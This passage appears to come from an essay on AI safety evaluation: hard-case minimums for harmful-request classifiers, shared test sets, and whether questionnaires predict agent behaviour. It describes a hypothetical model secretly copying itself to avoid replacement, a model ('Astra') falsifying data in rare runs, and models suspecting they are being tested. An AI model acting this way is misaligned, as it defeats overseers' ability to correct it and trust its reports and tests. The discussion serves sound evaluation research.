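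A minimum for each kind of hard case would also remove the reward for adding easy ones. The imaginary classifier that scored 97.5% on 950 easy requests and 50 hard ones would reach 99.3% if its developer added 9,000 more easy requests. Those additions would help it meet a rule about the overall score, but not one requiring a separate result on at least 59 hard requests. Chalkidou and colleagues recommended something similar for rare cancers in breast screening.

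Seedat and colleagues found disagreement between methods, which supports the objection that nobody agrees on what makes a request hard. A regulator could still list known styles of disguise, as the European Commission listed hepatitis C genotypes, or define a hard request as one that several named older classifiers miss. The second approach would need correct labels and would be unfair to new versions of those classifiers. Both approaches would need regular updates.

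Finding and paying for the cases is a more practical problem, as in MedTech Europe's dispute over rare blood specimens. Harmful requests are easier to produce than blood specimens because people can write them, but experts still have to label them, and a small company may not be able to afford thousands. The best solution is probably for an independent body to collect one shared test set and test everyone's classifier on it. If it couldn't find some kinds of case, it could report that they are missing, as the hepatitis rules allow manufacturers to do.

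A shared test set would also give every developer a strong reason to tune its classifier to that set, the same risk FDA sees in reused test images. Hiding the cases and replacing them regularly would reduce this risk, but would make the test more expensive and its mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

Developers have good reason not to publish some of the cases. A realistic request about a chemical weapon might contain technical details, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. But developers can still say how many cases there are. Publishing the size of the Gray Swan set, for example, didn't reveal any of the attacks. A developer could likewise publish the number of requests in each category, how it chose them, and how many its classifier missed.

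The most serious objection to a minimum is that it could create false confidence. A company might present a pass as proof that its classifier is safe, when a pass only shows good results on the listed kinds of request. Reporting the result as "misses fewer than 5% of harmful requests in each of these twelve styles" instead of "passed" would make it harder to misread. Even with a minimum, the search for new styles would have to continue.

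Most of these objections are weaker against a rule that only requires disclosure. Such a rule wouldn't need an agreed scale or a shared test, and a developer with few hard cases could still release its classifier. Customers would see that its recall on disguised requests was measured on 20 cases. But disclosure wouldn't stop a company from releasing a classifier after a weak test, and preventing that is the main advantage of a compulsory minimum.

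### Would harder questions show what an agent does?

Setting a minimum number of cases also means assuming that the test measures the right thing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that many safety tests don't. They criticise tests that briefly describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do or which action is right. One of their examples, from the TrustLLM benchmark, puts the model in the role of a babysitter choosing between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

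That question is very easy, but a harder one could have the same weakness. In a hypothetical example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model working inside an AI company has access to the company's files and learns from an email that a safer version will replace it the next day. The questionnaire describes this situation in a few sentences and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself.

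A real agent in that position would receive a stream of workplace material, such as messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to notice the opportunity to make a copy without being asked about it, and it could act through a long series of commands instead of choosing from two answers. The software around the model would also affect its behaviour by selecting what it sees and carrying out its commands.

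Questionnaire results therefore support a claim about agents only if a model's answers predict what it does once it has tools, and if its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They compare these questionnaires with psychological ones, which are useful only if, for example, people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way. They also doubt that a model can accurately report what it would do.

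They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. They don't object to every use of such tests. For instance, a questionnaire can still measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgements.

Their main argument applies especially to rare failures, though it isn't about them. They note that a few departures from good behaviour can matter a great deal for safety. Apollo's test shows how a questionnaire can miss such departures. Astra falsified data in about one run in 600, so even if its answers matched its conduct perfectly, a single question would almost certainly have produced a reassuring reply.

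More hard questions would help with part of this. They could separate models that all score close to 100% on easy questions, and asking each one many times could reveal rare bad answers. But they would only give a more precise measure of a model's answers, which may differ from how it acts as an agent. If a model gave 10,000 good answers and no bad ones, a tester could conclude that it gives bad answers to such questions less than 0.03% of the time. The same model, working as an agent, might still act badly in 1% of comparable situations.

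A tester could check whether a model's answers predict its actions by asking it about a hundred situations and then placing it in each of them as an agent. If the answers predicted the actions well, developers could use questionnaires as a quick first test. Even if they didn't, a model that said it would copy itself should be tested further. A good answer would be much weaker evidence, because describing the right action is easier than carrying it out under pressure.

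Behavioural evaluations largely avoid the problem with tools, since they record what the agent does. Evaluators still have to show that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use, which is difficult when models often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's simulation reduces this problem by continuing real tasks. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work.
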